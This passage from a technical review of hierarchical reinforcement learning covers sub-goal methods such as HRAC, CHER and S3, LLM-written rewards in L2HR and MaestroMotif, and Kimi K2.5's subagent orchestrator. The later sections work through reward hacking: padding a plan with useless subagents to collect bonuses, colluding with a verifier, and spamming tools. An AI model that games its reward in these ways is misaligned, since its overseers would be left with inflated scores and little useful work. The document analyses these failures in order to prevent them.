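Nachum and colleagues turned the bound into a training method. A neural network learns a compression in which the present state and the next few actions predict where the ant will end up, and they added corresponding terms to the worker's reward. They compared the method with four other ways of choosing the goal space and with an ideal case in which the manager used the ant's true coordinates. In some tests, they replaced the ant's coordinates with an overhead image of 5 by 5 pixels. Except on some simple tasks with a moving point in place of the ant, only their method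 came close to the ideal case. The training does not guarantee a small ε, because the theorem depends on the worst mismatch over all states and behaviours, while the network minimises an average over the experience collected so far.

A compression of this kind assigns each state a single point in the space of targets. In *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead learn a probability distribution over possible compressions, to cope better with random events. They report better results than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and in environments with random elements.

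### Targets within walking distance

Even a good goal space contains targets behind walls. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) proposed restricting the manager to targets that the worker can reach before the next order. The method, HRAC, measures distance as the smallest average number of steps that any policy would need to reach the target, so a target just beyond a wall counts as far away.

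They proved that, under certain conditions, the restriction does not worsen the best achievable performance. Suppose the best target is 30 steps away and the manager gives a new order every 10 steps. The first 10 steps of a shortest path to that target must also be a shortest path to the state they reach, since otherwise a shortcut would make the whole path shorter. So if the manager names that nearer state instead, the worker can take the same 10 actions, and the manager can give its next order from the same place as it would have with the distant target.

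The proof assumes that actions have no random effects, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the worker always takes a shortest path. HRAC's worker does not fit the last assumption very well, because in practice it is still rewarded for straight-line closeness to its target. Long detours are less likely to be needed when targets are nearby, but a worker with this reward may still head into a wall instead of going around it.

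When actions have random effects, the restriction can reduce the return. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of the work, derives a limit on this loss. When the best manager would set a distant sub-goal, the restricted manager instead chooses a sub-goal from the places the worker might have reached after k steps, with the same probabilities. If the worker always reached its sub-goal, the outcome would be identical.

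Suppose that the order for the distant target would take the worker to A 80% of the time and to B 20% of the time. The restricted manager then names A in 80% of cases and B in the rest. If the worker goes to the wrong one of the two places 10% of the time, it ends up at A with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability has changed by 0.06. The largest such change anywhere in the environment is the mismatch rate μ, and the bound, after combining its two terms, is

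loss ≤ μkR_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.99, k = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound comes to 50,000μ, while the highest possible return is 1,000. The bound is therefore informative only when the mismatch rate μ is below 0.02; at 0.06 it would be 3,000, which rules nothing out. It correctly gives zero when nothing is random, but it does not show that the restriction is safe for a robot that often slips.

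HRAC does not know the true walking distances, so it estimates them from experience. Whenever the ant passes through two states within k steps of each other, the program marks the pair as adjacent. A neural network learns from these marks to judge new pairs. The manager then pays a penalty proportional to

max(d/k − 1, 0)

where d is the estimated distance in steps. With k = 10, a target 10 steps away costs nothing and one 30 steps away costs 2 times the chosen weight. Early in training the estimates tend to be too high, because a wandering ant may take 50 steps between two places that are 8 steps apart.

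Zhang and colleagues tested HRAC on two grid worlds with random disturbances, on Ant Gather and on two versions of Ant Maze, with five training runs per task. The baselines were HIRO, a version of HIRO that rewarded the worker only for reaching the target, and two other hierarchical methods. HRAC did about as well as HIRO in the grid maze, and in the other four tasks it learned faster and finished with a higher score than every baseline. It did about as well with learned distances as with perfect ones, so errors in the estimates did little to limit its performance. It also kept its advantage over HIRO when the researchers added random noise to the ant's position at each step.

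### Counting the worker's failures against the manager

A poor result does not tell a manager what went wrong. The target may have been useless, or it may have been good but too difficult for the present worker. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding the worker's return to the manager's objective:

manager's objective = return in task reward + λ × return in worker reward

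Suppose two sub-goals bring no progress on the task, but the worker reaches the first and misses the second by a long way. The added term is much lower for the second, so the manager can distinguish the two failures. The method, called CHER, also calculates during training how a small shift in the sub-goal would change the worker's return, and adjusts the manager accordingly.

The weight λ has to be small, because the easiest target to reach is the place where the ant already stands. Suppose the ant advances 5 units in ten equal steps, which raises the task reward by 20. The worker's rewards are then −4.5, −4 and so on up to 0, for a total of −22.5. If the manager told the ant to stay put, both the task gain and the worker's rewards would be 0. With λ = 0.01, the advance is worth about 19.8 to the manager, so it sends the ant forward. With λ = 1, the advance is worth −2.5, so the manager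 would do better to keep the ant where it is, at the expense of the task. Kreidieh and colleagues used values between 0.005 and 0.02.

Kreidieh and colleagues compared CHER with a flat agent, with the same hierarchy at λ = 0, with HIRO, and with HAC, another method that adjusts stored experience to allow for a changing worker. The tasks were Ant Gather, Ant Maze, a two-legged robot dribbling a football, and a simulated motorway where automated cars had to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Each result came from ten training runs. They report that CHER outperformed the existing methods. On the motorway, CHER's cars learned to leave gaps that stopped waves of braking from spreading, and average speed rose. None of the other methods improved on traffic made up entirely of human drivers.

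In CHER, only the manager takes the other level into account. In 2024, Luo and colleagues proposed a method based on mutual reachability, in which each level responds to the other during training. The aim is to prevent a manager stuck on bad targets from holding its worker back as well.

### Penalising uncertain outcomes

A sub-goal can be reachable but still risky. Srivastava and Jerath (2026) give the example of a robot that can head for a narrow doorway or a nearby junction of two hallways. It can reach either, but it sometimes fails to get through the doorway. Their method, S3 (Stable Subgoal Selection), steers the manager towards the junction.

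S3 trains a neural network to predict where the worker will be at the end of an order. The prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, so it can represent two separate outcomes, such as "through the door" and "stuck outside it", without averaging them into a point in the middle of the wall. The spread of the whole prediction measures how uncertain the order is. The manager's reward then includes a potential-based shaping term that penalises spread. (S3's potential depends on the target as well as the state, so Srivastava and Jerath rely on later extensions of the guarantee by Ng and colleagues, and their published algorithm omits the discount factor that these require.)

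S3 is built on top of HRAC and was compared with HRAC and HIRO on the three obstacle courses. The table gives the average success rate and standard error over five training runs of 5 million steps.

| Course | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0.0% ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

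Only the difference on Ant Fall is convincing. There, a small error in placing the block decides whether the ant can cross, so it makes sense that avoiding uncertain outcomes would help. On Ant Push, HRAC's standard error is as large as its average. Because success rates cannot be negative, this happens only when one run accounts for the whole average. One of the five runs must have succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four almost never or never. No run was close to the 18% average, so comparing it with S3's 18.6% means little.

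HIRO's scores are also far below the 66%, 92% and 99% in its own paper. Those scores came from the best policy found in each training run, and the runs were twice as long. The rewards may differ too. Srivastava and Jerath describe the reward in Ant Maze as typically sparse, given only for reaching the goal, whereas HIRO's manager received a distance-based reward at every step. Readers can use the new table to rank the three methods under one set of conditions, but not to conclude that S3 does better than HIRO did in 2018.

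Srivastava and Jerath also varied the time between sub-goals on Ant Maze from 5 to 100 steps. The ant finished fastest with a new sub-goal every 10 steps, and training became unstable at intervals of 50 steps or more. Shorter intervals make the worker's final position easier to predict but give the worker less time to do anything useful.

### A reachable target in the wrong place

All these methods help the manager choose targets the worker can reach. A reachable target can still make the task impossible, as in Ant Push. The ant starts at (0, 0), the block is at (0, 8) and the final target is at (0, 19). Suppose the manager sends the ant to (0, 8). The ant walks north and reaches that point by pushing the block ahead of it. The worker has met the sub-goal, but the block now fills the only passage and the ant cannot pull it back.

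None of the repairs is sure to prevent this order. HRAC allows each step of the route because every target along it is close enough. CHER credits the order when the worker succeeds. S3 penalises the order only if its outcome is uncertain. In training, S3's manager learned to keep the ant away from the area where a push would close the passage. After 1 million steps, many of the predicted end points still fell in that area, but after 5 million they were clear of it. Small differences in the ant's approach to the block led to very different results, which is the kind of uncertainty S3 is meant to penalise. If the ant had pushed the block into the passage the same way every time, the spread of end points would have been small, and so would the penalty.

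The task reward misleads the manager at first but can eventually correct it. At (0, 8) the ant is 11 units from the target and earns −11 per step, compared with −19 at the start. The correct first move is left to (−8, 0), where the ant earns −20.6. The manager has to try the correct sequence often enough to learn that it ends with a reward near 0. HIRO's 92% success rate shows that this is possible with enough training, even without a penalty on the manager for distant or uncertain sub-goals.

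In 2025 Khorasani and colleagues addressed usefulness more directly. Their method learns a causal graph of which sub-goals make others possible and uses it to focus exploration on the sub-goals that matter most for the final goal. In Ant Push, such a graph might record that the ant can reach the target only after moving the block to the right. A sub-goal is still useful only in the sense that it helps reach the goal the designer specified.

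The benchmarks do not test whether that goal was the right one. In HIRO's obstacle courses, an attempt succeeds if the ant is within 5 units of the target at the last step, but the manager's reward at every step is the negative of the ant's distance from the target. A failed attempt can therefore earn more reward than a successful one. Suppose one ant in Ant Push gets to within 6 units of the target in 100 steps and stops there, while another approaches slowly and is 4 units away at the end. The first fails with a total reward of about −3,650, and the second succeeds with about −5,750.

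Neither measure covers everything a person would want from a walking robot. HIRO's navigation episodes continue after a fall, so an ant that tips over and slides to the target counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues warn that training may break in counterintuitive ways when the reward function is mis-specified. However, their experiments, like the others here, assume that the task reward is correct. The success rates therefore measure how well a hierarchy closes the delegation gap, and an error in the task reward would leave them unchanged or raise them.

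## Rewards written from plain-language instructions for each level

Success on the ant courses depended only on where the ant ended up, but a designer often also cares how a robot does its task. Qian and colleagues address such preferences at two levels. The manager needs a reward for choosing the right sub-tasks in the right order, and the worker needs one for doing each sub-task in the right way. They had a language model write both rewards from plain-English instructions.

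One of their test environments, iTHOR, simulates a kitchen where a robot carries two apples and two eggs from a table to the sink. The robot earns 10 points for each object it delivers and pays a small charge for every step. The manager has four options: pick up an apple, pick up an egg, place an apple and place an egg. Qian and colleagues added two instructions:

- After placing an object, the robot should next pick up one of the other type, if any are left on the table.
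- The robot should stay at least 1.5 metres from a stool while fetching or placing an egg, but need not do so for an apple.

The task reward covers neither wish, so both belong to the design gap.

### What a flat reward cannot state

A flat reward r(s, a) depends only on the state s and the action a. Qian and colleagues replace it with two functions:

- the manager's written reward, r_H(o⁻, s, o), depends on the previous option o⁻, the state s and the next option o;
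- the worker's written reward, r_L(s, o, a), depends on the state s, the current option o and the action a.

They add these to the rewards that the hierarchy already has:

manager's total = task reward collected while the option runs + r_H(o⁻, s, o)

worker's total = reward for completing the sub-goal + r_L(s, o, a)

The order of objects needs r_H because the state records where everything is but not the order in which it got there. Suppose the kitchen robot delivers an apple and then an egg in one run, and an egg and then an apple in another. Both runs reach the same state, with the robot at the sink, its gripper empty, one object of each type in the sink and one of each on the table. The robot should next fetch an apple in one run and an egg in the other, but a flat reward has to give each action the same number in both.

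The manager's written reward can use the previous option to separate the two runs:

| Previous option | Next: pick up an apple | Next: pick up an egg |
|---|---|---|
| Place an egg | 5 | 0 |
| Place an apple | 0 | 5 |

The stool instruction needs r_L for a similar reason. Suppose the robot is walking to the table with an empty gripper, and its next step would bring it within 1.5 metres of the stool. The step should be penalised if the robot is fetching an egg but not if it is fetching an apple. The state and the action are the same in both cases, so a flat reward must penalise both steps or neither. The worker's written reward can subtract 1 point when the option is "pick up an egg" and nothing when it is "pick up an apple". On the way back to the sink, a flat reward would be enough, because the state records which object the robot is holding.

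Any flat reward can also be rewritten in the two-level form. The two-level form is therefore strictly more expressive.

The result is about what a reward can express, and a robot can sometimes follow an instruction that its reward doesn't express. A flat reward function could reward the robot for delivering an apple first, then an egg, then the other apple, then the other egg, because the state is different at each step. (This workaround is not in the paper.) The robot would alternate correctly, but only in that order. If it began with an egg and then delivered an apple, it would reach the shared state above, where it would be rewarded for fetching another apple.

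The added expressiveness comes from information that a designer could also supply without a hierarchy, by recording the last delivery and the current errand in the state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown more generally that each of the three kinds of task it examines includes cases that no reward can express if it ignores the agent's history.

The two-level form has a similar limit, because r_H depends on only one previous option. For example, in a kitchen with more fruit, the instruction might be "never deliver more than two apples in a row". A robot that has delivered an egg, an apple and another apple must not fetch an apple next, but one that has delivered an apple, an egg and another apple may. The state and the previous option can be the same in both cases, so r_H cannot distinguish them.

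### How L2HR writes and filters the rewards

L2HR (Language to Hierarchical Rewards) is the method that Qian and colleagues built on this design. It works in five steps:

1. The language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, receives a description of the task, excerpts from the environment's code, the lists of options and actions, an instruction for the worker and some coding advice. It writes eight candidate worker rewards as short programs.
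2. L2HR discards programs that do not compile or that use variables the environment does not supply.
3. It trains a worker on each remaining reward and keeps the workers that complete their sub-goals often enough.
4. The model writes eight candidate manager rewards from the manager's instruction, and L2HR checks these programs too.
5. L2HR trains a manager on each valid reward, together with one of the surviving workers, and returns every pair that earns enough task reward.

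The instructions are more technical than the method's name suggests. With expert-written rewards, Qian and colleagues found that the alternating order in iTHOR was very sensitive to the size of the bonus. They therefore told the model that an option can take up to 30 steps, and that the bonus should be much larger than the step penalties but smaller than the reward for a delivery. They also divided the instructions between the levels by hand. A user who wrote all their preferences in one paragraph would have to divide them too, or have another program do it.

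For comparison, Qian and colleagues joined the same instructions into one, had GPT-4o write flat rewards from it, and added these rewards at both levels of the hierarchy. Some of the resulting programs ran without errors but failed to implement part of the instruction. In another environment, a robot should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other. The bonus in one program for this task depended on which supply the robot had delivered last. GPT-4o created its own variable for this and set it to −1, with a comment that the value was "to be inferred from context". No supply has the code −1, so the bonus is always zero.

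A flat reward printed for iTHOR has a worse fault. While everything is still on the table, it gives 5 points for any command to pick up or put down an object, even if the command fails. Picking up the right object gives 10 points. Much like the bicycle that circled its starting point, a worker that kept trying to put something down with an empty gripper could in principle collect 500 points in a 100-step practice run, the longest allowed. The paper does not report a robot that did this, but an earlier version by Qian and colleagues reports that flat rewards in iTHOR led to unintended reward accumulation and that few of the robots completed the task.

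### Results in three environments

Qian and colleagues tested the method in iTHOR and two other simulations. In Rescue World, a robot delivers food and medical kits. It should finish delivering one type before starting the other, and avoid danger zones while carrying something. In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad and should chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce. Kitchen comes with fixed workers, so only the manager needed a written reward.

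They generated 24 candidates for each method and environment. The table gives the percentage of trained agents that followed each instruction perfectly. For the flat and two-level rewards, it counts only agents that completed the task.

| Environment | Written rewards | Order of sub-tasks | Manner of doing them | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | None | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| | Flat | 12.5% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
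| | Two-level | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Flat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Two-level | 87.5% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | None | 0% | – | 0% |
| | Flat | 10% | – | 10% |
| | Two-level | 92.9% | – | 92.9% |

The two-level programs also had fewer coding errors in all three environments, and more of them left the agent able to finish its task.

In Kitchen, a flat reward can specify the chopping order, but it is harder to write than a reward that uses options. The state includes which ingredients the agent has already chopped, and an expert's flat reward produced the right order every time. Only one of GPT-4o's flat candidates did, because the program had to work out from coordinates and single moves which ingredient the agent was chopping. With options such as "chop onion" available, the same instruction took a few simple comparisons. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement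 Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) also splits tasks into short sub-tasks to make rewards easier to write, and notes that methods which write one reward for a whole task often need human feedback or a long search.

In iTHOR, the robot behaved worse around the stool with a flat reward than with no written reward, with average scores on that instruction of −35.2 and −23.4 respectively. Qian and colleagues found that the flat programs penalized the robot for being near the stool only when it picked up or placed an object, so they did not discourage it from passing near the stool on the way.

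In iTHOR, the experts' flat reward kept the robot away from the stool on egg trips, but also on apple trips. It still received a perfect score for the instruction because the measure counts only violations. The flat reward earned 7.8 of 15 points for alternating objects, while the experts' two-level reward earned all 15.

### Two rewards, two places for a mistake

In the iTHOR results, errors at the two levels added up. Of the robots with two-level rewards, 12.5% broke the rule about order and 25% broke the rule about the stool. No robot broke both rules, so 37.5% broke one or the other.

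Writing a separate reward for each level also means that neither level has information about the other's penalties. The penalty for approaching the stool counts toward the worker's total but not the manager's, which deliberately creates a small delegation gap. If the only route to an egg passed the stool, the manager would keep assigning the egg as a sub-goal, and the worker's behavior would depend on whether the penalty outweighed its reward for completing that sub-goal. At 1 point per step near the stool and 10 for picking up the egg, the worker would take a short route past the stool but not a long one. A flat reward does not have this problem, since Qian and colleagues add it at both levels.

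L2HR's filters cannot detect a robot that ignores its instructions, because they measure completed sub-goals and task reward. The score for how well behavior fits the designer's wishes is available only after training. Judging by the percentages for Rescue World, 13 manager-worker pairs passed the filters, and nine of them followed both instructions. L2HR returns all 13, so someone has to watch them to find the four that did not follow both.

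Choosing the pair with the highest task reward could make the problem worse, because following the instructions lowers task reward and a robot that ignores them can look better. In iTHOR, subtracting the points for the two instructions from the total leaves an average task reward of 31.6 for robots with no written rewards and 27.2 for those with two-level rewards.

Qian and colleagues tested whether people would notice the difference. They recruited 40 participants online and kept the answers of the 30 who passed attention checks, half for Rescue World and half for Kitchen. Participants read the instructions, watched videos of agents that had completed the task, and rated each agent from 1 to 5 without knowing how its reward had been written.

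| Instruction | Flat | Two-level |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one type of supply at a time | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World: overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chopping order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

Ratings for avoiding danger zones were similar, as one would expect, since the state in Rescue World records whether the robot is carrying something.

The participants judged the videos against the same text that GPT-4o had turned into code. Their ratings therefore measure how faithfully an agent follows the instruction, and an omission in the instruction would not lower them. If the designer mentioned the stool because the robot had once broken an egg on it, a robot that keeps 1.5 metres from the stool but knocks the egg against the table would still deserve a 5. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only in simulation and that the problem of finding the right set of options is still unsolved.

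### MaestroMotif: learned skills and a programmed manager

L2HR starts with options that the environment supplies and a task reward that already works. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) uses neither. The researchers returned to NetHack and built a hierarchy with five skills, which are options as Sutton and colleagues define them. The Discoverer explores a dungeon level, the Descender and Ascender find the stairs, the Merchant deals with shopkeepers, and the Worshipper uses altars to identify cursed items.

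Each skill's reward comes from Motif, the method behind the hallucinating NetHack agent. Here a person describes each skill in a sentence or two, and Llama 3.1 70B chooses the game excerpt in each pair that fits the description better. The scoring network learns a score r for each excerpt such that

probability of choosing excerpt 1 = e^r(1) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2))

For example, scores of 2 and 1 mean the model should choose the first excerpt about 73% of the time. The program removes low scores and uses the rest as the worker's reward.

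Such a score shows which of two moments is better but not when a skill is finished. A larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, therefore writes Python code that determines when each skill may start and when it stops. It also writes the manager used in training, which alternates between exploring and changing levels, and calls the Merchant near a shopkeeper and the Worshipper near an altar. The workers then learn by playing under this manager.

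The skills had to be trained together. When Klissarov and colleagues trained each skill in separate games, most did not learn to maximise their own rewards. The Merchant skill, for instance, cannot be trained until another skill has brought the player to a shop.

For a new task, a user describes what the player should do, and the larger model writes a new manager program. Nothing is trained further. Klissarov and colleagues compared this with Motif agents trained for each task, and with agents trained on the task reward and the game's score:

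| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif | Task reward and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines, a side branch | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Reach the Delphi, the oracle's level | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

On three multi-stage tasks, MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8%, 7.1% and 7.9% of games, while the other methods that take language instructions never succeeded. Giving Motif all the text that MaestroMotif had received did not help, which supports the view that the hierarchy explains MaestroMotif's better results. The Delphi task also requires the player to reach the Delphi level, so an agent can't complete it by hallucinating an oracle on the first level.

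### Where a wrong skill reward would enter

A skill's description is the most direct source of error. Under the Ascender's description, the model should dislike staying on a level "no matter the consequences". Taken literally, this gives no weight to the player's survival. Rewording a prompt affected Motif, which is a reason to treat such phrases with care, although the paper does not test other wordings.

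The language model may also lack the information it needs to apply a good description. In early experiments, the game's messages alone did not produce distinct rewards for the five skills. Klissarov and colleagues added the player's dungeon level and experience, and the changes over the previous 100 steps. Without the player's statistics, performance fell to almost 30% of its full value. The changes also mattered because a single excerpt does not show whether a hungry player was full or close to fainting a moment ago.

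MaestroMotif may also reward repetition. Like Motif, it reduces the reward for repeated observations, but it counts repeats only within the last 20 steps. A worker that repeated a rewarding event every 25 steps could therefore collect the full reward each time. Klissarov and colleagues do not report such a loop, and ending the skill soon enough would prevent it.

Using a model to judge success directly would remove the learned score, but the model could still judge wrongly. In their overview of the field, Klissarov and colleagues cite work in which a model's judgements of success matched those of a perfect evaluator up to 92.9% of the time. Training could still lead a worker towards the cases where they disagree.

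MaestroMotif's manager is a fixed program. Unlike the cleaning robot's manager, it does not learn from the consequences of a bad skill and keeps calling the same skill however badly it turns out, so protection has to come from checking the program beforehand. The language model writes a small simulated test, runs the manager in it and revises the code up to three times. Klissarov and colleagues concede that this is not foolproof.

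A manager program printed in the paper illustrates the problem. The task was to find the Gnomish Mines, eat there after getting hungry, and then go to the Delphi. The instructions to the model said that finding food "happens by activating the Discoverer skill", so the program marks the food as eaten as soon as it calls the Discoverer, and starts the trip to the Delphi when that skill stops. It never checks whether the player was hungry or ate anything, and none of the five skill descriptions mentions eating. The player may still eat, as in one game shown in the paper, but the manager would leave the Mines either way.

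Klissarov and colleagues suggest letting the manager adapt during play, either by showing the language model a record of what happened or by using reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would need a reward for the manager, and they propose using Motif to produce one for each task.

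## Language-model orchestrators that are rewarded for delegating

MaestroMotif's manager was a fixed program, so it could not learn from a skill that turned out badly. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, describes a manager that does learn. Kimi K2.5 is a language model that can work as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts, assigns each part to a new model instance called a subagent, and combines the answers. According to Kimi's announcement of the model, this "Agent Swarm" can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for one task.

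During training, the developers gave the orchestrator a bonus for creating subagents. This is a shaping reward, like the one that led the bicycle agent to ride in circles, but it goes to the manager of a hierarchy. A badly chosen bonus widens the design gap, and the manager may give orders that earn the bonus without helping to complete the task.

### Training the orchestrator alone

Reinforcement learning changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on frozen earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator receives their answers as observations, much like the text of a web page it has opened.

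The developers give two reasons for this. First, the final result is a poor guide to which subagents did well. Suppose ten subagents each look up one fact, and the task fails because one gets it wrong. Training all ten on that result would discourage the nine correct lookups along with the wrong one. If a task succeeds despite a subagent's mistake, training could reinforce that mistake. Second, training every level together is unstable. HIRO had a version of this problem, because the effect of a given instruction changed as its worker improved.

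Freezing the subagents has a drawback, as it did for HIRO's ant on the obstacle courses. A frozen subagent cannot learn to give the kind of answer its orchestrator needs, so the orchestrator has to learn what its subagents can do and word its instructions to suit them. The developers start training with small subagents to save computation and later switch to larger ones, so the orchestrator may have to relearn some of this.

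### Three terms in one reward

The orchestrator learns to maximise

r_perf + λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish

where

- r_perf scores the result of the whole task;
- r_parallel is a bonus for creating subagents;
- r_finish is the share of subagents that complete their sub-tasks.

The coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two bonuses. The developers lower both to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the task.

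The bonus for creating subagents is meant to prevent "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself even though it could delegate. An orchestrator that has not yet learned to divide a task may score lower when it delegates than when it works alone, so it can stop delegating before it learns to do it well.

But an orchestrator can also collect this bonus by creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the task. The developers call this spurious parallelism and describe it as reward hacking. They added r_finish to prevent it. This term rewards completed sub-tasks, which they argue steers the orchestrator towards feasible divisions of the task.

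### When useless subagents pay

An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. Suppose the task is to find the years in which 12 companies were founded. A correct table earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Let r_parallel be the number of subagents divided by 20, capped at 1, with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.3. In the last two plans below, the orchestrator gets nothing useful from its subagents and does the research itself, while their replies distract it.

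| Plan | Correct tables | Sub-tasks finished | Average reward without r_finish | Average reward with r_finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subagents | 60% | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 subagents with three companies each | 80% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| 20 subagents, all told to "research the companies" | 50% | 25% | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 20 subagents, all told to report today's date | 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.30 |

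Without the completion term, creating 20 useless subagents earns more reward than the sensible plan, although it produces fewer correct tables. The completion term corrects this when the orders are so vague that most subagents never finish, but not when the orders are trivial. If every subagent is told to report the date, they all finish, so that plan collects the full completion bonus and earns the most reward. A completion term can therefore be gamed in principle, because it measures whether a sub-task was feasible, not whether it was useful. The ant that reached its target by pushing a block into the only passage had the same problem.

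The effect of this reward term also depends on what counts as finishing a sub-task. The developers refer to successful completion of assigned sub-tasks, but Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, describes the term as rewarding subagents for reaching termination. Under that looser test, a subagent that stopped with a wrong answer would also count as finished. The docking robot's stopping rule similarly covered both success and failure.

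### Counting only the slowest branch

The developers also limit how long the orchestrator can take, using a measure they call critical steps. For each stage of the work, they add the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent, and then sum over the stages:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose each company takes 5 steps to research, and creating the subagents and writing the table take 1 step each. An orchestrator working alone needs 60 + 1 = 61 critical steps. With four subagents researching three companies each, it needs 1 + 15 + 1 = 17. If one subagent gets nine companies and the other three get one each, it needs 1 + 45 + 1 = 47, because the orchestrator must wait for the slowest subagent. The plan with 20 subagents reporting the date needs 63, because the orchestrator still does all the research itself.

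With a limit of 30 critical steps, only the even split can finish. The date plan never produces a table, so its reward falls from 1.30 to 0.80, below the even split's 1.20.

However, the orchestrator could add useless subagents to a useful plan. Suppose it creates the four research subagents and, in the same stage, 16 more that report the date. The slowest branch still takes 15 steps, so the total remains 17. The table is correct 80% of the time, every sub-task finishes, and the reward is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.6, the highest of any plan here. The developers correctly point out that excess subagents bring little benefit under the critical-steps measure, but the measure doesn't penalize them either.

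Lowering the weights fixes most of this. Even without a step limit, the date plan scores lower than the four-subagent plan once λ₁ drops below 0.375. The padded plan scores higher than the four-subagent plan whenever λ₁ is above zero and ties with it at zero, so the orchestrator has no reason to drop the 16 extra subagents. The model's general training also rewarded it for saving tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. That reward would discourage padding only if it counted the subagents' tokens.

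The example treats r_parallel as a reward for the number of subagents, which fits the developers' name for it, "instantiation reward". Zhang instead describes it as a reward for real speed-up compared with working alone, in which case the 16 extra subagents would add nothing to the reward. A designer copying this reward would need to decide which version to use.

### Observed and anticipated failures

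Kimi's developers appear to have seen serial collapse themselves, since they call it "a common failure mode" in Kimi's announcement. There is less evidence that they saw spurious parallelism. They define it when they introduce the completion term and explain how the term should prevent it, but they give no example or count, so they may have met the problem in training or only foreseen it.

The developers report that accuracy and parallelism both rose during training. This rules out serial collapse in that run but not padding, because an orchestrator could learn to divide tasks better while also creating subagents it did not need. To tell better division from padding, they would have to retrain the orchestrator without the completion term, or count how many subagents' answers contributed to the result. Zhang notes that the public material lacks the ablations (comparisons with one part removed)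 that others would need to reproduce the method, and does not disclose when or how fast the weights fall.

The finished system gains from at least some of its delegation. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many facts from the web, K2.5 scored 72.7% alone and 79.0% with subagents. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure information, it scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with subagents, but a method for managing the model's memory raised its score to 74.9% without subagents. The developers also report that subagents cut the time for wide searches by a factor of up to 4.5. This speedup is based only on the time until the answer arrives, so it does not show whether some subagents did nothing.

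Independent tests offer slight evidence that orchestrators can delegate too much. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models directing subagents on 400 examples of eight kinds of task. It measured the average number of subagents running at once and the time this saved compared with running the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number.

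The training bonus could have left K2.5 with this habit, but there are other possible explanations. Qwen3.5, from a different developer, also ran far more subagents at once than most of the models. All ten models worked from prompts in a framework that did not let the orchestrator use tools or solve tasks itself, and K2.5 was not trained that way. Gao and colleagues attribute the differences in time saved to how well each orchestrator organized the work, since waiting and repeated work can cancel the benefit of running more subagents.

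### Five failure modes in the survey

Zhang lists spurious parallelism, under the name pseudo-parallelism, as one of five kinds of reward hacking in systems of several language models.

| Failure mode | What earns the reward | What the agents do | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-parallelism | Running subagents in parallel | Create subagents that do no useful work | Completion term, critical steps |
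| Free-riding | The team's result, shared equally | One agent contributes almost nothing | Estimate each agent's own contribution |
| Communication padding | A judge's score for each message | Write longer messages | Reward settling the question, not length |
| Tool spam | Successful tool calls | Make redundant calls | Reward calls only if the task succeeds |
| Verifier collusion | The verdict of a similar model | Drift together with the judge until its scores mean little | Use an independent check, such as a proof checker |

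According to Zhang, published work has reported all five and directly measured at least two, but the list does not identify those two. It describes communication padding as observed in systems where models debate one another, while for pseudo-parallelism it cites only Kimi's countermeasures. The five are therefore not equally well established.

Unlike the other four, free-riding arises when every agent learns from the task reward, the arrangement that removes the delegation gap. Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding prevents it, because a worker that does nothing never reaches its own sub-goal and so gets no reward. A designer who gives workers the task reward to keep them from pursuing the wrong sub-goal may leave them with little incentive to act. Kimi's developers avoid choosing between the two rewards by not training the subagents.

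Zhang also describes failures specific to learning to delegate. An orchestrator may send nearly all the work to one subagent that was slightly better than the rest early on. It may copy subagents' summaries into its own record, which looks like progress but adds no information. Serial collapse may also return as the bonuses fade, which is why the developers lower the weights gradually. Zhang knows of no principled schedule for doing this, and argues that an orchestrator will later exploit any bonus strong enough to teach it to delegate.

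### ParaManager: a bonus with a ceiling

Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, limit the bonus in a different way. Their orchestrator, ParaManager, is a small language model with 4 billion parameters that directs larger ones. It works in up to 12 rounds and can make up to four calls to agents or tools at once in each. Its reward is a plain sum of four terms, each between 0 and 1:

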